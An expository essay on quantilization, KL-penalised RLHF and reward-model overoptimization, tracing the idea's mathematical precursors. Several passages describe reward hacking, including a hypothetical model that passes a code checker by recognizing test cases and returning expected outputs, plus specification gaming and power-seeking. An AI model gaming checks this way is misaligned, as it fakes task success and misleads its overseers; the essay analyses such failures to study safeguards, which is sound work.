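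### True reward rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with different values of β and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries, to test how far a learned reward could be trusted. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually people liked the summaries less when the reward model rated them higher. One of the policies reached a KL divergence of about 250.

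Measuring such curves precisely would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores, which they call gold rewards, as the truth. After using it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

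With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

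The formulas also imply that, with best-of-n sampling, the gold reward falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to raise the gold reward and to lower it after the peak, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

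One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence and raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory of the exponential tilt predicts. But the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

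Gao and colleagues' gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so their experiment can't show where people's judgements differ from what they actually want. They also didn't expect models of that size to manipulate the reward deliberately. The experiment therefore measures how well a penalty protects against a proxy's errors about a known target. Protecting against those errors is easier than protecting against a loss that nobody has measured.

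*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the length of answers changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimization.

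Other researchers have tried to improve the reward instead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) builds on Gao and colleagues' setup and combines several reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' study as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that they found no clear law for how the curves change with the amount of preference data.

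### Recipes without a fixed reference

The KL penalty remains popular, but developers have often dropped it when training reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. These models learn largely from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

The KL penalty was originally meant to keep a model close to the data its learned reward came from, because the reward is reliable only near that data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) sets β to zero because its reward is a rule that checks the final answer, and such a rule is not limited in this way. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) adds that the model diverged substantially anyway, and that keeping a copy of the reference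 model in memory wasn't worth the compute.

Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) also resets the reference model periodically, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training and stops further progress.

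Setting β to zero and updating the reference model during training both remove any useful bound relative to the original model. With β at zero, the ceiling on the density ratio, exp(R/β), is infinite. The trained model's divergence from its starting point is still finite if training stops in time, but its size isn't known in advance. With a moving reference, the density ratios from each stage multiply, so even a cap of 10 at each stage would mean that after five stages the policy could take some actions 100,000 times as often as the original model. Later references are also harder to trust because each was produced by optimizing the same imperfect score.

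The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has its own safeguard that looks more like a density cap. It compares the policy with a very recent version of itself and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, which was 20% for InstructGPT. But that earlier version is replaced with every batch, so the changes can compound. A token that became 20% more likely in each of 50 batches would be about 9,100 times as likely as at the start, and InstructGPT's training had 500 batches. Gao and colleagues found that this safeguard seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

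### Quantilization by accident

Some readers in online discussions of quantilizers have noticed that developers already keep language models close to an earlier policy. Quantilization and the KL penalty both limit how far a policy moves from a reference distribution to raise its score. That similarity alone is not enough for Taylor's guarantee, so it does not support the stronger claim that developers have been building quantilizers by accident.

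Quantilization needs a base distribution with a low expected hidden cost. Ziegler and colleagues' reference model had learned from web pages and books, which nobody had vetted for safety. InstructGPT's reference model is closer to Taylor's proposal because it learned to imitate demonstrations by about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened. But no one estimated its expected hidden cost, and imitation adds errors. Developers use the reference model because it writes well, but they aren't satisfied with its behavior, so they train it further.

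The guarantee also needs a density cap. In Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. If people prefer the first answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. With β = 0.02, the exact tilt multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. A target for the KL divergence doesn't supply a cap either. At Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats, at least one continuation must be about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and the increase for others may be far larger.

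The bound that does hold for a KL-regularized policy, k × exp(R/β), applies to the exact tilt, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues checked this in an experiment where they knew the reward. They estimated the best possible policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the model's reward was still well below the best achievable at its KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

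The comparison wasn't feasible at larger divergences, because sampling almost never finds the high-reward texts that matter. If rewards followed a normal distribution exactly, the best policy for β = 0.1 would score ten standard deviations above the reference model, at a divergence of 50 nats. Finding such texts by sampling would take more than 10²¹ draws. A model with a lower average reward than this policy isn't necessarily safer, since it may raise the probability of particular texts by more than the policy would.

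Ordinary training with a KL penalty is therefore related to quantilization but lacks its guarantee. Best-of-n sampling from a fixed model is closer to quantilization because it obeys a density cap.

### A penalty on ranks

The method in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) comes closer to a quantilizer, although its inventors had a different aim. It replaces each answer's reward with the answer's rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so an answer that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. It then applies the usual KL penalty to this new reward.

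Replacing rewards with ranks was meant to simplify training. The exponential tilt's rescaling constant, Z, is normally too hard to compute. DPO avoids computing it by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were, so using them makes Z always equal to β(exp(1/β) − 1). A developer can therefore train on individually scored answers instead of pairs.

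This is exactly the tilt on the unit interval, where x is also a rank. The largest density ratio is

exp(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))),

which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. Choosing β therefore fixes a density cap in advance, as choosing q does, which an ordinary KL penalty can't do. Extreme rewards also lose their special influence, as they do with a quantilizer.

A quantilizer still scores higher under the same cap. The cap holds only if the tilt and the ranks are exact, but in practice developers estimate each rank from a limited sample of answers, and the trained network only approximates the tilt.

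### Distance without direction

A KL penalty measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the change was good. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can increase its KL divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues saw this by accident when a programming error reversed the reward while they were asleep. They had told the people comparing texts to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The penalty still worked and kept the text fluent, which made the output worse than the gibberish the model would probably have produced without it.

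A subtler case arose in their summarization experiments, where the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for online posts and 98% for news. People chose its summaries over human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of news articles, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Most of the copied summaries were accurate, but the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. The reward didn't include that preference, and keeping the model close to GPT-2 didn't add it.

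A small KL budget can even favour crude exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models with less capacity, whether from fewer parameters or a smaller KL budget, rely more on simple features such as length. A small budget may have this effect because writing longer answers in general uses less of it than learning which answers need more detail.

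The same problem affects rewards from automatic checkers. Suppose a model solves a programming task 1% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The other 98% of attempts fail. The checker accepts both solutions and cheats. Training could raise the share of either solutions or cheats to 50%, while shrinking everything else in proportion. In both cases the pass rate is 50.5% and the KL divergence is 1.61 nats, so the penalized reward is identical.

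The exact tilt and a quantilizer would both keep solutions and cheats equally common, because the two have the same reward and neither method has another way to tell them apart. But the quantilizer's density cap limits the cheating directly. With q = 0.1, the model cheats at most 10% of the time, however the checker's errors are arranged, whereas a KL limit of 1.61 nats allows it to cheat half the time.

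## Is quantilization a new result or a known one rediscovered?

Nearly all the mathematics in quantilization is older than Taylor's work. Optimization researchers were sampling from the top fraction of a distribution in the 1990s, reinforcement learning theorists were using the inequality behind the cost bound by 2003, and the optimality theorem is a form of a statistical result from 1933. Taylor combined these parts to handle a score that may be wrong in unknown ways, and used human behaviour as the trusted distribution. According to GreaterWrong, Taylor published the first post on 28 September 2015 and the version with an adversary on 9 January 2016.

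### Sampling from an elite

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, searches for good solutions by repeated sampling. It draws a batch of candidates from a distribution, keeps the best-scoring fraction (the "elite", often the top 10%), fits a new distribution to the elite, and repeats. If the elite is the top 10% and the fit is exact, the distribution after one round is that of a 0.1-quantilizer.

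A second round keeps the top tenth of the top tenth, which makes a 0.01-quantilizer, and a third makes a 0.001-quantilizer. On the unit interval, three rounds leave only the points between 0.999 and 1. With k = 0.001, the possible hidden loss is 1, enough to cancel the whole score. Users of the method want it to continue until nearly all the probability is on the best solution, so it soon becomes more selective than a mild quantilizer. They also choose the starting distribution to cover the possibilities well and don't need it to be safe.

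Another difference appears when scores depend partly on luck. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that keeping a fixed top percentage of noisy results doesn't maximize expected value. Suppose half the candidates always score 1, and the other half score 3 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky candidates average only 0.6, but they produce every score of 3, so they fill the top tenth. The paper also offers a variant that does maximize expected value.

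Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so it doesn't favour actions that only turned out well by luck. A quantilizer built from recordings may favour them. Carey, for example, ranked each recording by the score it attained, which would favour lucky players in any game where chance matters.

*Quantile Maximization*, a work of economic theory, is not a precursor of quantilization, despite the similar name. Its agent picks the option with the highest median utility, or the highest value of some other quantile. That quantile describes the possible outcomes of one option, whereas a quantilizer's q is a share of the available actions. The economic agent also doesn't sample its actions or need a trusted distribution.

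### Errors under a new policy

In 2003, Rémi Munos used the inequality behind Taylor's cost bound to study how errors spread in reinforcement learning. A learner fits a function to data to estimate the future reward from each state. The average error on the data may be small, but a policy based on those estimates may spend its time in states that are rare in the data. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as it appears in the data, the average squared error over the states it visits is at most C times the average on the data. Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient.

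For example, if the average squared error is 0.01 and C = 10, the new policy's average squared error is at most 0.1. Replacing the squared error with the hidden cost c, and C with 1/q, gives Taylor's bound. Both proofs multiply a limit on the density ratio by a non-negative quantity and sum the results.

Munos's version also covers policies that act over many steps, which Taylor's original bound handles only by treating a whole course of action as one choice. But in Munos's analysis C is a property of the problem and is assumed to be finite, whereas a quantilizer's designers choose 1/q and build the agent to satisfy it.

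Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, comes closer to the safety claim. A differentially private study limits how much the probability of any published result can change when one person joins or leaves the database. In a 2014 textbook, Dwork and Aaron Roth show that joining the study can change a person's expected utility by at most a fixed factor. This holds for any non-negative utility function over future events, so the analyst doesn't need to know the person's function. With a factor of 10, this is the same protection against unknown consequences that a 0.1-quantilizer offers relative to γ, except that differential privacy requires the limit in both directions.

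So by 2015, privacy researchers already had a bound on expected loss that holds whatever the losses are. But they compare a study that includes someone's data with one that doesn't, while Taylor compares an optimizing agent with a trusted person.

### The quantilizer as a hypothesis test

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how best to test one statistical hypothesis against another. A test assigns each possible observation a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. The statistician fixes the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and tries to maximize the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Under Neyman and Pearson's lemma, the statistician rejects the first hypothesis for the observations that are most likely under the second relative to the first, adding observations in that order until the test reaches the permitted error rate. In the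 standard modern form, the test randomizes at the boundary.

To turn this into quantilization, let the observation be an action and let the first hypothesis be that it came from γ. The second is that it came from a distribution δ that multiplies each base probability by the action's score:

δ(a) = γ(a)U(a)/Ū,

where Ū is the average score under γ. The scores must be positive, but adding a constant to all of them achieves this without changing their order. The likelihood ratio δ(a)/γ(a) is U(a)/Ū, so ranking by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by score. If the test rejects action a with probability φ(a) and has an error rate of q, the matching policy is γ(a)φ(a)/q. Since φ(a) can't exceed 1, the policy obeys a density cap of 1/q, and its expected score is Ū/q times the probability of correctly rejecting γ. The best test therefore gives the best policy.

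At the trading desk, suppose the index fund scores 1, shares score 2 and selling puts scores 4, so that Ū is 1.6. The best test with q = 0.2 always rejects γ after seeing puts, which uses 0.1 of the error rate. It rejects γ a third of the time after seeing shares, which uses the other 0.1. Dividing each 0.1 by 0.2 gives puts and shares a probability of 0.5 each, the same as under the 0.2-quantilizer. The quantilizer's rule for ties at the cutoff corresponds to the randomized part of the test.

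### The tail average, line by line

Financial risk theory contains the theorem with almost no translation. Banks often measure risk by the superquantile, or conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. By the early 2000s, financial mathematicians had shown that it is also the highest expected loss that anyone can produce by reweighting the cases under a density cap. Rockafellar states the general result for a level α, where the worst fraction is 1 − α. Setting α = 1 − q gives this match:

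| Risk theory | Quantilization |
|---|---|
| Original probabilities P₀ | Base distribution γ |
| Loss X | Proxy utility U |
| Density Q = dP/dP₀ | Density ratio w = π/γ |
| Q never exceeds 1/(1 − α) | w never exceeds 1/q |
| Highest value of E[XQ] | Highest expected score under the cap |
| Average of X over its upper tail | Average of U over the top fraction q |
| Probabilities that reach that value | The quantilizer's policy |

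A formula that Rockafellar developed with Stanislav Uryasev also supplies a short proof. For any constant C and any policy π that obeys the cap:

1. E_π[U] = E_γ[wU], because π equals wγ.
2. E_γ[wU] = C + E_γ[w(U − C)], because w averages 1 under γ.
3. E_γ[w(U − C)] ≤ (1/q) E_γ[max(0, U − C)], because w is between 0 and 1/q.

So no policy under the cap can score more than C + (1/q) E_γ[max(0, U − C)]. The quantilizer reaches this limit when C is the score at its cutoff, since w is then 1/q for every higher score and 0 for every lower one. On the unit interval with q = 0.1, setting C = 0.9 gives 0.9 + 0.005/0.1 = 0.95, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected score. Setting C = 0.8 gives a limit of 1, which is valid but higher than any policy under the cap can reach. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula defines the superquantile as the lowest of these limits over all C.

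Finance researchers had also connected the superquantile with hypothesis testing before Taylor's paper. Schied's *Risk Measures and Robust Utility Functionals* treats an investment problem as one of Neyman–Pearson type and solves it explicitly for risk measures built from quantiles.

Risk theory and quantilization solve the same maximization problem. In risk theory, a pessimist reweights the cases to make a known loss look as bad as possible, while in quantilization, the agent reweights its own actions to raise the score. A financial mathematician could therefore have answered Taylor's question immediately if anyone had asked it.

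### The case for the theorem

The strongest argument that quantilization is new rests on its optimality theorem. The theorem applies to a designer who can find a policy that is safe on average but knows only that the hidden cost isn't negative. Taylor showed that this designer should cap the density ratio between the agent's policy and the safe one, then raise the probability of the highest-scoring actions up to that cap. Even if the mathematics was already known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma takes the limit on errors as given and risk theory takes the loss as known, so neither gives a reason to impose a density cap on an agent.

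The step from an unknown cost function to a density cap is also standard mathematics. Among non-negative functions with an average of 1 under γ, the one with the highest average under π is nonzero only where the density ratio π/γ is largest. Rockafellar's pairing of finite-average losses with bounded densities relies on the same fact. Taylor's contribution is therefore choosing the problem and connecting the steps that lead from it to the rule.

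Quantilization and the KL-regularized policy are each optimal for their own problem, so optimality alone doesn't set quantilization apart. The theorem is a reason to prefer quantilization only if the designer knows no more about costs than their average and has some reason to believe that figure. A designer with evidence about the spread of costs has a different problem, and the older theory already covers many such problems.

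Ortega and Lee had also shown in 2014 that a KL-regularized agent acts as if an adversary were altering its rewards. Taylor's adversary is constrained differently, and Taylor used it to represent mistakes by the people who wrote the score. That use is the part of the safety interpretation most likely to be new.

### The case for the KL penalty

One reader of the quantilization literature calls a KL penalty against a pretrained model a more mathematically elegant version of the same idea. This view has much in its favor. Training can penalize divergence one token at a time. Unlike a quantilizer's cutoff, the penalty changes smoothly with the policy, which suits gradient-based training. KL regularization also takes account of how much better one action scores than another.

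The strongest practical argument may be that developers can estimate a KL divergence by averaging over a sample of the trained model's replies, but can't estimate the largest density ratio that way. If the trained model gives some reply once in 100,000 attempts and the reference model gives it once in a trillion, the ratio is ten million. Yet that reply adds only about 0.00016 nats to the divergence, and a sample of 1,000 replies has a 1% chance of containing it. To be sure of a density cap, developers have to build it into the way they choose outputs, as best-of-n sampling does.

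The same example shows the argument's weakness, since a harm that occurs only with that reply becomes ten million times as likely. The KL penalty is easier to measure because it is an average, but for the same reason it can stay small despite a large increase in the probability of a rare event. The density cap limits that increase. Both rules aim to optimize without going far from a reference policy, but the KL penalty does not give designers who know only k the same guarantee. KL-based control is also not a refinement of quantilization, since Todorov published his method nine years before Taylor's first post.

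### A few bits of output

A critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a very short output, one that picks whichever string of at most n bits leads to the best result. The critic claimed that, up to a fixed number of extra bits, this optimizer does as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. A 0.1-quantilizer would then correspond to about 3.3 bits and a one-in-a-million quantilizer to about 20. MIRI's researchers had already considered limiting an AI's inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with the idea, so the critic regarded quantilization as a failure.

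The first half of the argument uses a base distribution over computer programs in which shorter programs are more likely. The best n-bit program then has a base probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is slightly smaller than that, the quantilizer samples only from programs at least as good as this one, so it does at least as well as an optimizer that picks the best n-bit program.

For the other half, a short program can produce a fixed list of pseudo-random strategies. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so one should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and specifying its position takes about n bits. The optimizer can therefore specify a strategy that passes the quantilizer's cutoff. The environment must allow the optimizer to act on such a description, for instance by walking to a computer and typing in the program.

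The first half fails when γ describes human actions, because people may almost never choose a plan that is simple to describe. Suppose 20 bits are enough to describe a high-scoring plan that hands control to a dangerous maximizer. Its probability among random programs is about one in a million, so a quantilizer with q set to one in a million could choose it every time. If people would choose it only once in a trillion decisions, a quantilizer over human actions with the same q would choose it at most once in a million.

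The second half still holds if the list consists of samples from human behaviour, but the system it describes is then less alarming. Suppose traders write ten proposals and the AI replies with the number of the one it ranks highest. The AI outputs 3.3 bits and is also a best-of-ten sampler with a density cap of 10. Limiting the output protects people here because the traders wrote everything on the list.

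The equivalence doesn't refute Taylor's bound, even over programs. If all n-bit programs are equally likely under γ, an optimizer that always picks the best one has a density ratio of 2ⁿ, so the bound still applies. But random programs almost never do anything useful. If a task needs a 100-bit program, the cap on this ratio must be about 10³⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Good human proposals are common enough that a cap of 10 can already help.

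The critic's objection therefore depends mostly on replacing human actions with programs. It becomes strong again when q is very small. Choosing from a list of a trillion human-like proposals takes 40 bits, and such a list may well contain the once-in-a-trillion plan.

### What a second discovery would show

Independent discovery can support claims that a proof can't settle, such as whether a rule is useful or its assumptions are reasonable. It doesn't make a proof more certain, because anyone can check the steps. If a second researcher would arrive at an idea 40% of the time when it is sound and 10% of the time when it isn't, the second discovery multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by four. But if the idea can fail only through a doubtful assumption that both researchers take for granted, the second would arrive at it equally often whether or not it is sound, so the odds don't change.

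Carey describes *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) as an independent rediscovery of quantilization. Mishra et al. trained a network to predict how a simulated two-jointed arm would move, then used it to plan. An unrestricted search for the best sequence of actions tended to find sequences unlike any in the training data. These scored well only because the network's predictions for them were wrong, and they failed in the actual environment.

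Mishra and colleagues' remedy was a second network that learned what the recorded action sequences look like. It turns eight numbers, called a latent code, into a segment of ten actions resembling those in the data. The planner then searches over codes instead of actions, usually for about 100 steps. They say this keeps the search within the region where the predictions are valid.

Mishra and colleagues' account of earlier research covers models of motion and doesn't mention quantilizers, so they may well have arrived independently at the idea of searching near known behaviour. But they didn't arrive at Taylor's rule or bound. Their planner looks for the code with the highest predicted reward, without choosing at random from a top fraction or limiting how unlikely the chosen code may be. On the unit interval, an agent that maximizes over every action γ could produce plays x = 1.

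They also assumed less about their base distribution. The recordings came from an arm making smooth random movements, with 500 sequences in the simplest setting and 5,000 in the other two. The researchers needed the network to predict the results of these movements well, which they could test, but they didn't have to assume the movements were good or harmless. A quantilizer's designers need γ to have a low hidden cost, which by definition they have no measure of.

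The case supports the diagnosis behind quantilization, that a strong search finds the errors in a learned estimate by leaving the data. Jaques and colleagues reached a similar view while working on melody generation. But this agreement gives little support to the assumption that human-like actions are safe on average. Mishra and colleagues used random movements, and although Jaques and colleagues kept their model close to a network trained on real songs, they did so to preserve what it had learned about music and used the reward to correct its faults. *Embedded Agency* questions the assumption directly, asking where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that it is tempting to raise the setting for acceptable risk, because performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

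### Who cites whom

Several later papers on quantilization can't count as independent support. Everitt and colleagues cite Taylor's paper and thank Taylor for comments on quantilization, and Carey extends Taylor's theorems. Both papers are evidence that other researchers found the framework worth developing, which is weaker support than if they had discovered it independently.

Taylor (2016) describes the earlier literature in a research agenda written with colleagues at MIRI. Its section on "mild optimization", meaning agents that don't try harder than they need to, lists several relatives of quantilization, including Simon's satisficing, regularization in machine learning, stopping training early, and limits on how far ahead a computer opponent searches in a game. The section doesn't mention KL control or the work on risk measures that contains the optimality theorem.

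The agenda states that, as far as its writers knew, "no one has yet attempted to regularize against excessive optimization", and explains that nobody had a clear measure of optimization to penalize. But by 2012 Ortega and Braun had proposed penalizing an agent for each unit of information it used in departing from its prior behaviour, and in 2010 Peters and colleagues had limited KL divergence because large steps could ruin a policy. Neither group was trying to contain a powerful AI with a faulty goal, so the agenda's statement is defensible if it refers to that purpose, but the mathematical tools had already been published.

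Carey goes further and calls quantilization the first formal proposal for dealing with specification gaming, where an agent scores well by doing something its designer didn't want. The agenda lists earlier candidates. In 2011, Daniel Dewey published a framework for agents that learn what to value. In a 2015 draft, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed measuring an agent's impact as the divergence between the state of the world if it acts and if it follows a default policy. Taylor and colleagues object that this penalizes good effects as well as bad ones. For example, an agent told to build a house might lower its measured impact by keeping the owner out.

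The papers that brought the KL penalty into language models didn't draw on Taylor, and Carey's references include no work on KL control or financial risk. The venue may have contributed to this. Taylor's paper appeared at AAAI's workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society, alongside work on robot ethics and forecasting AI progress, where a control engineer or financial mathematician was unlikely to look. Such gaps between fields are common. Rockafellar remarks that researchers in distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst case over many possible probability distributions, seem unaware that it is a branch of a much older theory of risk.

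### What followed from the framework

Everitt and colleagues proved a guarantee that doesn't require a trusted policy, which the older theorems don't directly provide. They don't resolve whether an agent could set its own threshold for reward readings as it learns, rather than have its designers set it.

Kosoy's efficient algorithm for harm that adds up over steps is closer to known methods. The caps limit how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Those frequencies obey linear equations, the caps are linear too, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the best policy can be found by solving a linear program. The idea for the caps came from Taylor's question, but researchers have used linear programs to plan sequences of decisions since the 1960s.

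Carey's comparison of quantilizing, imitating and maximizing is more distinctive. Designers can use it to choose among the three according to whether the score can be too high, too low or both. Its most useful finding is that in some cases a quantilizer has no guarantee, and it identifies those cases.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also includes quantilizers among the decision rules it uses to analyze when agents tend to keep their options open. It gives them a uniform base distribution γ. Their tendency to keep options open comes from this distribution, which nobody had reason to trust. Suppose three of four options preserve an agent's power and one gives it up. If γ is uniform and every assignment of scores to options is equally likely, a quantilizer preserves its power three-quarters of the time, whatever q is. If γ instead gives the three options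 a combined probability of 3%, a 0.5-quantilizer picks them at most 6% of the time, whatever the scores are.

*Embedded Agency* raises a problem that doesn't arise in hypothesis testing or portfolio theory. A quantilizer that improves itself or builds a new agent has no special reason to make the result a quantilizer. Tests and portfolios don't design successors, so the older theorems didn't need to guarantee that a density cap would carry over to one.
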